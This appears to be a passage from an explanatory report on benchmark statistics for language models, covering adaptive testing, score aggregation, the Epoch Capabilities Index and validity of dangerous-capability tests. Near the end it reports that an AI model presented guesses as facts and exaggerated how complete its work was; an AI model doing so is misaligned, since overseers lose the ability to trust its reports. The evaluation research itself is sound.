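If every earlier model failed an item, the results show only that it is very hard, so all such items get about the same maximum difficulty. A new model that outperforms all earlier ones will quickly reach these items, and the test then has no basis for choosing between them. They are also the most likely to have wrong answer keys, as the previous section explained, so the protection against mislabelled items is weakest for the strongest models. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly refitting the parameters with results from newer models.

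An item's discrimination also depends on which models are used to estimate it. Madaan and colleagues set aside their 14 best models and calculated a simple measure of discrimination from the rest. Items that separated the weaker models well often failed to separate the stronger ones, which all answered them correctly. Other items did separate the stronger models but had looked useless because every weaker model failed them.

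### Models with different strengths

The two-parameter model assumes that a language model with higher ability is more likely to answer each item correctly. Luo and colleagues examined 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard and found large exceptions. They used a latent-space item response model, which places language models and items on a map and treats a language model as more likely to answer an item correctly when the two are close together.

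For example, two of the models answered nearly the same number of questions correctly (3,253 and 3,239), but the first got 92% of the questions about adjective order right and the second got 56%. On counting objects, the first got 39% and the second got 61%.

Some differences between models have little to do with the subject of the questions. On a task about who is telling the truth, one model got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another did the reverse. Their totals are nearly equal, but a short adaptive test could rank either one far above the other, depending on which items it selected. Requiring a fixed share of items from each task and each correct answer would reduce this risk but make the test somewhat less informative.

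### Other languages

Translating a benchmark does not preserve its item parameters. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used item response theory to fit about 100 models' results on school maths problems in 11 languages and on MMLU questions in seven. Between pairs of languages, the rank correlation averaged about 0.5 for item difficulty but only about 0.1 for discrimination. Within one language, the parameters agreed well when fitted separately to two halves of the models, so noise in the fitting doesn't explain the gap.

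Choosing items by discrimination can be harmful even within a language. Dhar and colleagues kept the most informative half of the items in each MMLU subject area and checked how well accuracy on that half ranked models left out of the fitting. The median rank correlation with the full set was 0.93 when they chose items using only the difficulties from the two-parameter model, and 0.83 when they also used discrimination. This suggests that an evaluator who wants a fixed subset should rely mainly on difficulty. It doesn't contradict the results for Fluid Benchmarking, which chose items separately for each model and scored the models by ability.

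### Too few models to fit the items

Human exams can use thousands of test-takers to estimate each question's parameters, such as its difficulty, but a language benchmark may have results from only a few dozen models. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), many benchmarks don't have results available for individual questions. In simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026), the error in question parameters was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking one model the same question repeatedly makes that model's result more precise but doesn't increase the number of models.

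The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can make up for part of the shortage. In a simulation, using 50 models with these probabilities and 100 with only right-or-wrong results fitted the items slightly better than using 200 with only right-or-wrong results. The simulation assumed that both kinds of result have the same average, but in real MMLU data the probabilities were systematically lower than the accuracies.

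Adaptive tests are especially vulnerable to fitting errors because they select the items with the highest estimated discrimination, and many of those estimates are high by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by splitting their models into two halves. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and refitted them on the other. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse, the items' discrimination in the second half was only 38% of what it had been in the first. When the fitting procedure pulled extreme values towards the average, the figure was 76%.

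Even with 76% of the expected discrimination, a well-matched item would provide only 58% of the expected information, because information depends on the square of discrimination. The true standard error would be about 1.3 times the reported one, so a test that stops at a set precision would stop too early.

### Results on safety benchmarks

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied adaptive testing to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, using results from up to 192 models. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that look suspicious, and avoid falsehoods. The researchers estimated the item parameters from three-quarters of the models and tested the method on the rest.

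On three of the eight benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard), about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The resulting model rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full sets, at 1% to 3% of the cost. With 25 items, the advantage over random choice shrank to between 4% and 21%, and with 50 items, random choice did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

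Results from a second study varied even more between benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks and measured how well it reproduced the full ranking of ten models left out of the fitting. On AIR-Bench 2024, with 5,694 items, six adaptively chosen items gave an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. The researchers suggest that the benchmark has only a few highly discriminating items, which an adaptive test finds immediately and a larger random sample eventually includes.

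On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice set of 11,435 questions, random choice was clearly better than adaptive choice. Random choice reached a correlation of 0.90 using about 556 questions, while adaptive choice reached only 0.82 using more than 3,000. This may be partly because only 19 models were available to fit all the questions, although adaptive choice worked reasonably well on another benchmark in the study with equally few models. A fixed subset drawn equally from four levels of difficulty reached 0.91 on SafetyBench, which suggests that the adaptive test concentrated on too narrow a group of questions.

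Spagliardi and colleagues also report that ability estimates separate models whose scores are near the maximum. On one set of 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Part of this wider spread is only a change of scale. The ordinary scores already show a clear difference, since a model scoring 95.7% gave 43 unsafe answers and a model scoring 99.9% gave only one.

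Whether an adaptive test saves money depends on how often evaluators will use it. If Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had needed to collect results from all 192 models on every item, they would have needed about a million answers. Even if ten items per benchmark were always enough, the test would save only about 5,200 answers per new model, so evaluators would have to test nearly 200 new models to make up for the initial million. If the earlier results are already public, as they were for Fluid Benchmarking, the saving starts with the first new model. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that running the full benchmark may be better for a single evaluation without such results.

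## Combining tasks into one score

Most suites report an overall score, usually a plain average over tasks, as in SuperGLUE. Suppose models A and B take three tasks of 400 items each.

| Task | Format | A (%) | B (%) | A's lead (points) | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Four options | 98.0 | 98.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Middling | Free text | 60.0 | 52.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Hard | Two options | 48.0 | 53.0 | −5.0 | 3.5 |
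| Average | | 68.7 | 67.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Only the medium-difficulty task separates the models, by 2.3 standard errors. Both models seem to be guessing on the hard task, where B was luckier. A is still ahead on average, but by only half a standard error, and B would have taken the lead with eleven more lucky guesses.

The easy task weakens the comparison less than the hard one, because a saturated task mainly makes the models look closer together, while a task at the floor can change their order. Suppose the models are equally good on the easy and hard tasks. Averaging the middling task with the easy one halves the expected gap, but it also nearly halves the error, so the ratio of gap to error only falls from 2.3 to 2.2. Averaging it with the hard task instead lowers the ratio to 1.6, because guesses on two-option items are as noisy as real answers on the middling task. The chance that B comes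 out ahead then rises to about 6%, from about 1% on the middling task alone.

### Rescaling scores before averaging

A plain average also mixes tasks with different chance levels. Evaluators often rescale each task's score y first, in one of three ways:

- centred accuracy: (y − c) / (1 − c), where c is the chance level
- z-score: (y − mean) / standard deviation
- min-max: (y − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

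The mean, standard deviation, minimum, and maximum come from the scores of all the models in the comparison. The table shows each method's result for the example, with A's score before B's.

| Method | Easy | Middling | Hard | Average | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 98.0, 98.5 | 60.0, 52.0 | 48.0, 53.0 | 68.7, 67.8 | A |
| Centred accuracy | 97.3, 98.0 | 60.0, 52.0 | −4.0, 6.0 | 51.1, 52.0 | B |
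| Centred, negatives cut to zero | 97.3, 98.0 | 60.0, 52.0 | 0, 6.0 | 52.4, 52.0 | A |
| Z-score | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −0.33, 0.33 | B |
| Min-max | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.33, 0.67 | B |

Centring multiplies every gap between models by 1/(1 − c), where c is chance accuracy. This factor is 1 for free text, 1.33 for four options and 2 for two. The adjustment is reasonable when the gap is real, because guessing halves the accuracy gap produced by any difference in knowledge on a two-option task. On the hard task, though, the gap is only noise, and centring doubles it. If the models are equal on the easy and hard tasks, centring raises the chance of ranking B first from 6% to 16%.

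With only two models, every z-score is 1 or −1, so B's half-point lead on the easy task counts as much as A's eight-point lead on the middling one. Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on the middling task, while on the hard task they all guess and luck alone produces a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Z-scores give both tasks the same spread, so a lucky 5-point lead on the hard task counts as much as a 20-point lead on the middling one. Min-max rescaling has the same fault, and its scale depends only on the best and worst models on each task. Under either method, adding a third model can reverse the order of the first two. These faults may help explain why both methods did badly with accuracy in the Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish tests described earlier.

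The centring formula that Qian and colleagues use also replaces negative scores with zero. On 100 four-option items, a guesser's centred score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Replacing negative scores with zero raises the guesser's expected score to 2.3 points, or to 4.0 on 100 two-option items. Adding items to each task reduces this bias, but adding tasks does not. A model that guesses on 20 of these four-option tasks still has an expected average of 2.3 points, whereas its positive and negative scores would largely cancel if the negative ones were kept.

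Setting scores below the guessing level to zero can also hide formatting errors. Epoch AI explains that a model can score below that level on GPQA Diamond because it gets no credit for answers in the wrong format. An evaluator who sees only a zero could mistake a formatting error for a lack of knowledge.

### Averaging by task or by category

If a suite has eight classification tasks and two generative ones, and every task counts equally, generation gets 20% of the weight. Averaging within each category first raises this to 50%. This stops the category with the most datasets from dominating, but each generative task now counts four times as much as each classification task. If all the models score at the floor on one of the generative tasks, a quarter of the overall score comes from a task that doesn't distinguish between them.

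Qian and colleagues found that the task average and the category average performed similarly overall, with the task average doing better in 56% of comparisons. On the Norwegian generative tasks, the category average did better in 98% of comparisons on distance from chance but only 29% on how steadily scores rose during training.

Weights can also reflect what people need. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for fields such as law and finance, which weight each capability by how often it appears in that field's real work. This makes the total more relevant to a buyer, but a large weight can't make a saturated test informative, because it only adds a larger constant to every model's score.

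Whatever the weights, it helps to publish the category averages next to the total, because a single average can hide differences between categories. Kapl and colleagues did this for their models of about 3 billion parameters. The grown model beat the conventional one on both multiple-choice and generative tasks, while the looped model's advantage was mostly in generation.

### Harmonic means

An ordinary average lets a model make up for failure on one task with success on another. The harmonic mean of K scores,

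K / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y_K),

makes this much harder. For scores of 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50 and the harmonic mean is 18. Raising the weaker score by 5 points lifts the harmonic mean to 25.7, but raising the stronger one by 5 lifts it only to 18.1. Kazemi and colleagues use a harmonic mean for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, so a model needs some success on all 23 kinds of reasoning to get a good overall score.

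The harmonic mean works well when every ability matters and models score above the floor on every task. Otherwise it gives the most weight to the least informative task. In the example above, with centred scores and negative scores set to zero, B's harmonic mean is 15.3 and A's is zero, entirely because of luck on the hard task. Adding a small constant to every score avoids the zero, but the constant then largely determines the result. A's harmonic mean is 2.9 if the constant is 1 point and 13.3 if it is 5.

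### Dropping, down-weighting or keeping a task

It is usually best to drop uninformative tasks when ranking a particular group of models. The evaluator should set the rule for dropping tasks before seeing the ranking, preferably using other models' results. Otherwise, the evaluator could choose the winner by choosing which task to drop. In the example, A leads by 3.75 points if the hard task is dropped, and B leads by 2.75 if the middling one is dropped.

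Down-weighting is more delicate. A standard way to combine measurements is to weight each by 1/error², but that assumes they all measure the same quantity. Here it would give 88% of the weight to the easy task, whose error is small only because both models get nearly everything right. If the models are equal on the easy and hard tasks, A's expected lead would fall to 0.6 standard errors. The weights that best separate two models are proportional to

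expected gap / error²,

assuming the tasks' errors are independent. They are zero for any task on which the evaluator expects no gap.

Tasks dropped from the average can still be worth running. If a new model scores 90% on the easy task after its predecessor scored 98%, the drop is nearly five standard errors and probably means something has broken. A first score clearly above chance on the hard task would be just as interesting. Both results are easier to notice when the evaluator reports them separately.

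### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Dropping old tasks and adding new ones makes it hard to compare models from different years, because they no longer share a test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out a method for linking them, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It applies the two-parameter model from item response theory to whole benchmarks:

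expected score = logistic(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which tends to be shallow if the questions vary widely in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML can therefore separate models over a wider range of capability.

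Models evaluated on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the old benchmark. Model Y scores 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one, so its capability is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore 3 units harder. If model Z scores 50% on the new benchmark, it is 3 units more capable than X, even though X and Z have no benchmark in common.

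One linking model is enough here only because the slopes are known, but the real fit has to estimate them as well. If Y were unusually bad at the new benchmark, that would distort the estimate for Z. If no models linked the benchmarks, either directly or through other benchmarks, the distance between X and Z could be anything. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs, and left out models with three or fewer scores.

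This approach largely solves the problem that saturated tasks cause in averages, because a score near 0% or 100% does little to narrow down a model's capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 determines capability to within about 0.75 points, but 95% determines it only to within about 4. These figures assume equal noise at every score. Under Epoch AI's current assumption that noise shrinks towards the extremes, the second figure would be about 1.7.

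Some evidence suggests that the combined score is more useful than its parts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used part of METR's data to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of a model's time horizon, then tested it on the remaining models. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A few benchmarks did better, but on at most 13 models each. Repeating the test today would be less convincing because the index now includes METR's time horizons among its inputs, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

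### The index in late 2026

The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks, with scores for 264 models. Epoch AI rescales each benchmark's scores so that the score expected from guessing becomes zero and, where it knows the benchmark's error rate, the highest possible score becomes one. If it has tested a model at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking, it uses the highest score on each benchmark. This is meant to capture the model's best performance, but it also favours models tested at more settings, just as taking the best of many prompts favoured models tried with more prompts in the earlier comparison.

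In November 2026, Álvarez and Barry replaced the index's original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one (*Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model and estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. A model now needs at least four rescaled scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to enter the index. Scores outside that range stay in the fit but no longer help a model qualify.

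The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November, above GPT-6 Astra's 169. The change of method moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The new method also allows direct comparisons, such as estimating a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

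### What the index assumes

Those probabilities hold only if one number can describe a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* supports this, reporting a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of 17 benchmarks and 0.68 across pairs from different categories. But correlations this high are easy to get when the models range from weak to strong, so they don't show that the benchmarks would rank models of similar capability in the same order.

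Models with similar general scores sometimes rank differently in a specific domain. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a general score of 166 in September, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. The second comparison was more useful for someone choosing a model to write software. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single score with four, including one for scientific knowledge and one for agentic tasks. Four of its ten fits converged to a slightly different solution, so the extra detail makes the results less stable.

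The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. In the original method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any questions. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them.

An undetected ceiling can distort the current version's estimates too. Suppose that, unknown to Epoch AI, a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 5% of questions. A very strong model with an expected score of 99.9% answers every question correctly but scores 95%. If the benchmark's noise parameter is 0.1, a typical value under the method's starting assumptions, the standard deviation at 99.9% is only 0.6 points, so the result is almost eight standard deviations too low. The fit then has to lower the model's capability or make the benchmark's slope shallower.

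Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that these intervals depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. The objection is sound, because one could stretch the top of the scale and change the logistic curve to match. The new scale would fit the same scores equally well and keep every model in the same order, but the 5 points between Astra and Fable 5.2 could become 10.

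## What selecting by difficulty does to validity

The selection methods described so far mostly check whether a task separates models. A task can separate models and still not support the conclusion people draw from it. Scores near the floor or ceiling can make equal effects look unequal, and choosing tasks by difficulty can unintentionally change what a test measures.

### Content, construct and predictive validity

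*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies ideas from psychological testing to AI evaluation. It treats validity as a property of a claim and the evidence for it, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured.

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the relevant parts of its subject. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's questions, which helps, but Salaudeen and colleagues warn that its selection criteria may have excluded relevant topics. GPQA's builders selected questions that a web search doesn't easily answer, so topics that are easy to look up will be rare in it, even if they are central to the science.

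GSM8K has a problem with construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Its creators present it as a test of informal reasoning, but they attribute its difficulty to reading comprehension as well as logic, and the problems also require arithmetic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) considers GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but calls for a clearer argument from anyone who uses it to make claims about logical reasoning.

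Predictive validity is how well scores predict some other outcome. Salaudeen and colleagues discuss the claim that models with higher GPQA accuracy will do better on a PhD qualifying exam. An evaluator could check this by giving models both tests, without first settling what scientific reasoning is.

Bean and colleagues count content and predictive validity as aspects of construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues treat them separately. The separation is more useful here because selecting by difficulty can improve one kind of validity and damage another. For example, dropping a task on which every model guesses may make the average score a better predictor but leave the suite without coverage of what that task was meant to test.

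### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The table lists some of their findings.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the ability it measures | 78.2 |
| The paper gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4 |
| The builders chose items at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3 |
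| The paper compares models with a human baseline | 32.4 |
| The paper reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0 |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. These figures are approximate because the two reviewers who each read a sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at a conference.

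Filtering items by difficulty is a form of what Bean and colleagues call criterion sampling, which means selecting items from a larger set by a fixed rule. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 46.2% used criterion sampling. The rule can also select for something other than difficulty. For example, students sit AIME, a difficult maths competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model that does well on AIME may still fail on similar problems with larger numbers. Someone who replaced school problems with AIME problems to make a test harder could make the arithmetic easier without noticing.

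### Equal gains that look unequal

Near the ceiling, a rise in ability increases the score only slightly, whether it comes from few-shot examples or a new training method. If a training method raises every model's ability by one logit, a free-text score of 50% becomes 73%, but 95% becomes only 98%, so the method seems to help weak models and do almost nothing for strong ones.

The table compares this case with two others. All the scores are invented.

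| Case | Weak model (%) | Strong model (%) | Gains in points | Gains in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains in ability | 50 to 73 | 95 to 98 | 23 and 3 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Larger gain for the strong model | 50 to 70 | 90 to 97 | 20 and 7 | 0.8 and 1.3 |
| Gain for one, loss for the other | 50 to 70 | 90 to 80 | 20 and −10 | 0.8 and −0.8 |

Significance tests don't protect against this mistake, because the two gains do differ in accuracy even though they are equal in ability. With 100 items and independent scores, an evaluator has a 93% chance of finding a significant gain for the weak model in the first row but only a 23% chance for the strong one. Testing the difference between the two gains directly would be more careful, but that difference is 20 points, or 2.8 standard errors, so it would usually be significant too.

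In statistics, an interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, as the method's effect on accuracy here depends on the model. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why many interactions in accuracy are ambiguous. In Loftus's example, people try to remember something for 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and accuracy falls further in the second condition. The larger drop is ambiguous because accuracy measures only indirectly how much information people have kept, and nobody knows the exact curve that connects the two. Loftus drew four possible curves. With two of them, people forgot faster in the second condition. With the third, they forgot equally fast in both, and with the fourth, they forgot more slowly in the second.

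If all we know is that accuracy rises with ability, only a crossover interaction is safe to interpret. In a crossover, the order of the results changes. In the last row of the table, for example, the method helps one model and harms the other. No rescaling that keeps scores in the same order can remove a crossover. Converting accuracy to logits removes one of the two non-crossover interactions in the first two rows and reverses the other.

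An experiment with two factors, each with two levels, has three effects: one for each factor and one for their interaction. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) go further in *Buy three but get only two*, arguing that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. The smallest effect in the first row is the interaction, and in the last row it is the method's average effect, a gain of 5 points that almost disappears in logits. By that argument, it would be a mistake to say that the method in the last row helps on the whole.

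The same problem can create a false trend across model sizes in few-shot evaluation. Suppose examples raise the ability of a small, a medium-sized and a large model by one logit each, and all three take the same four-option task.

| Model | Without examples (%) | With examples (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 26.3 | 28.6 | 2.2 |
| Medium-sized | 53.3 | 71.7 | 18.4 |
| Large | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.2 |

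An evaluator could easily conclude that in-context learning appears at medium size and then fades as models get larger. Neither change happened.

Loftus notes that the problem goes away if the curve is known, because one can then convert the scores and analyse ability directly. Item response theory provides one if its assumptions hold and the evaluator has good values for the chance level and the ceiling. However, the conversion can't recover lost precision. On 100 items, the weak model's gain in the first example is 1.0 logit with a standard error of 0.30, while the strong model's gain has a standard error of 0.86. It is better to give the strong model harder items from the same calibrated pool.

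### Correlations in a narrow range

People often judge predictive validity by the correlation between a benchmark and some outcome, such as how useful customers find each model. Salaudeen and colleagues list restricted range among the risks, because a relationship is hard to detect when all the scores are similar. If r is the correlation among all models, and the evaluator looks at a group whose scores have only u times the original standard deviation, the correlation in that group is

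r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

If the relationship is linear with equal scatter everywhere, a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 when the spread is halved, and to 0.37 when it shrinks to 30%. With 20 models, 0.37 is not significantly different from zero. The evaluator might reject a benchmark as irrelevant to customers even though its relationship with usefulness had not changed.

Random error makes this worse because it doesn't shrink when the spread of true scores does. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points among all models and 4.5 points among the best ones. A random error of 2 points hardly matters in the full group, but among the best models it lowers the observed correlation from 0.37 to about 0.34.

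One can also invert the formula to estimate the full-group correlation, but the estimate is usually too uncertain to use. With 20 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.37 is about −0.09 to 0.70 before correction and −0.28 to 0.96 after.

The correlation of 0.8 is the right figure for someone choosing among models of every quality, and 0.37 is right for someone choosing among the best. Benchmark builders tend to quote 0.8, but buyers are more often choosing among the best models.

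Restricted range also affects task selection. Evaluators commonly check whether a task correlates with others that should measure the same ability. A saturated task will fail this check even if its content is excellent, because its scores hardly vary. An evaluator who drops it should record the reason as saturation, since a low correlation near the ceiling is not evidence that the task measures something else.

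### How selection changes the subject of a test

Filtering out tasks that are too hard can remove whole abilities from a benchmark suite. Small models solve almost no competition maths problems, so a developer who keeps only tasks with scores above chance will drop all of them. FineTasks excluded tasks by the same kind of rule. Suppose the developer is comparing two training corpora that are identical except that one has mathematical text in place of a tenth of its web pages. On a suite without maths, a model trained on the corpus with more web pages may well score higher. The developer then trains a large model on that corpus and finds out only afterwards that the model is bad at maths.

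Removing tasks that are too easy changes the mix of tasks that remain. Suppose a pool of 1,000 reading questions contains three kinds, and the benchmark's builder keeps only the questions that a strong model fails.

| Kind of question | Items in the pool | Model's accuracy (%) | Items kept | Share of the pool (%) | Share of the new test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage contains the answer | 800 | 95 | 40 | 80 | 26 |
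| The answer also depends on an obscure outside fact | 150 | 50 | 75 | 15 | 48 |
| The wording is misleading or ambiguous | 50 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 26 |

The pool mostly tested reading. Three-quarters of the new test is trivia and trick questions, although the builder never set out to write or choose either kind. The title and passages haven't changed, so users would probably still call it a reading test. Some of the 40 remaining reading questions may also have been selected only because their answer keys are wrong.

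The builder could restore the original balance by fixing each kind's share of the test in advance and selecting by difficulty only within each kind. But if the 40 reading questions have to make up 80% of the test, the test can have only 50 items. The builder would usually do better to write harder passages or to accept some reading questions that the model gets right, since moderately easy items are still informative.

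This only works if the builder knows which skills each item requires. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling every GSM8K problem by how much reading and how much logic it requires, which would let a builder see whether a harder subset had shifted from testing one to testing the other. They also recommend sampling at random, or at random within categories, which only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed did.

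Checking that a new test ranks models like an older one is not enough to show that both measure the same ability. Fluid Benchmarking uses this kind of check for validity, comparing models' ranks on two benchmarks for the same ability. Models that read well also tend to know more facts, so a trivia test could rank a broad group of models much as a reading test would. But the trivia test would mislead in the cases that matter most, such as a model with unusually good comprehension and little knowledge.

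### Does a task at chance measure anything?

One can object that dropping a maths task on which every model guesses loses nothing, because the task wouldn't measure these models' maths ability even if the suite included it.

For ranking models, the objection is correct. In the example of the two corpora, keeping the maths problems would not have helped the developer. Both models would have scored near zero on them, so the average would still have been higher for the same corpus, with a little more noise. This is consistent with Heineman and colleagues' results for Minerva MATH, where small models' usual scores predicted the ranking of larger ones no better than chance.

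But the same task became a good predictor when scored in bits-per-byte at both sizes. The small models did differ in something related to maths, and a developer who had dropped maths from the suite would have missed it. So before removing an ability from a suite, an evaluator should try measuring it with an easier task or a more sensitive metric.

The objection also fails when the claim is about how much a model can do. Suppose a model's centred accuracy is 80% on each of four abilities and zero on maths. Its average is 64% with maths and 80% without. If all the other models also score zero on maths, dropping it doesn't change the ranking, but a customer who needs all five abilities should still know about the zero. If the evaluator drops maths, the result is more accurately described as an average over four named abilities than as "general ability".

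### Tests for dangerous capabilities

When an evaluation is meant to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, its difficulty should match that threshold rather than the current model's ability. If builders keep adjusting the test until current models score about 50%, scores will stay similar every year, even as models cross the threshold.

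The best difficulty also depends on which conclusion the evaluator hopes to reach. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs a task that any model with that capability could do, so that failure is evidence of its absence. Showing that a model has the capability takes a task at least as demanding as the real-world process. Most tests of dangerous capabilities aim to rule them out, because a realistic test of the whole process would be expensive and often dangerous.

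This is why saturation is such a problem for them. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a failure lowers the estimate to 0.3% and a pass raises it to 71%. If 95% of harmless models pass some years later, a pass raises the estimate only to 21%, which neither rules out the dangerous capability nor establishes that the model has it.

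Validity depends on the cut-off as well as the questions. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate measurement can still lead to an invalid claim if the cut-off doesn't suit the consequences of being wrong. Human performance is a convenient cut-off, but beating it can mean little if the task covers only a small part of the dangerous work.

### Saturated tests at Anthropic

*Section 2*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic had begun to put less weight on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company still considered catastrophic risks to be low, but this conclusion involved judgement calls because the model saturated many of the concrete tests.

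Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, assesses whether the model can automate AI research. The threshold is whether it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress. Recent models had passed the best human results on many of the automated tasks used to test this, so the company no longer gives those tasks much weight and did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It is also less confident than before in its judgement that this risk is low, partly because of the saturation.

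Four main kinds of evidence replaced the tasks:

- Staff used the model in their daily work and collected cases in which it fell short of a skilled researcher. It often presented guesses as facts, failed to verify important claims and exaggerated how complete its work was. Anthropic gives this evidence the most weight.
- CoBench, an internal test, gives the model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from some past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved.
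- A version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, fitted to internal results, and other internal measures show whether progress is speeding up.
- METR tested the model from outside the company and interviewed one of its researchers.

CoBench comes closest to matching difficulty to the threshold. Anthropic believes a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. But the test has its own validity problems. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on it than the older Claude Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations. The 85% figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, which no one can check until a model that can replace the staff exists.

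The capability index is the least direct evidence. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0, and Opus 5 scored 160.7. These scores suggest there was no sudden jump, but nobody knows which score corresponds to the threshold, so a model could cross it while staying on trend.

Staff experience has the best claim to content validity because it covers the actual work, but it is subjective and outsiders can't repeat it. The staff also work for the company that wants to release the model, which is a good reason to have outside testers as well.

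The biological tests could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities either. On a set of virology questions with images, expert virologists averaged 22% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. It also passed the 80% mark on two longer virology tasks. Anthropic does not claim to know whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but it assumes that the model can and applies the corresponding safeguards. This is a sensible response, but it is only available where the safeguards are practical.

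Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold for novel weapons, mainly because experts working with it noticed weaknesses such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, highlights this dependence on labour-intensive evaluations. Such evaluations are hard to saturate but involve few people. The experts also disagreed. Two chemists rated the model's help as equal to its predecessor's and comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third rated it zero. In June, Anthropic had already said it was much less clear that Claude Mythos 5 fell below this threshold than it had been for earlier models.

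One biological test shows how to keep comparing models without moving a threshold. Models analyse measurements of RNA sequences and then design new sequences, and Anthropic compares their results with those of 57 skilled people. It found that two stricter measures separated recent models better. One of them uses the median quality of a model's designs instead of the quality of the best design. Anthropic now reports both stricter measures but still applies its thresholds to the original ones, which match how it assessed the human participants.

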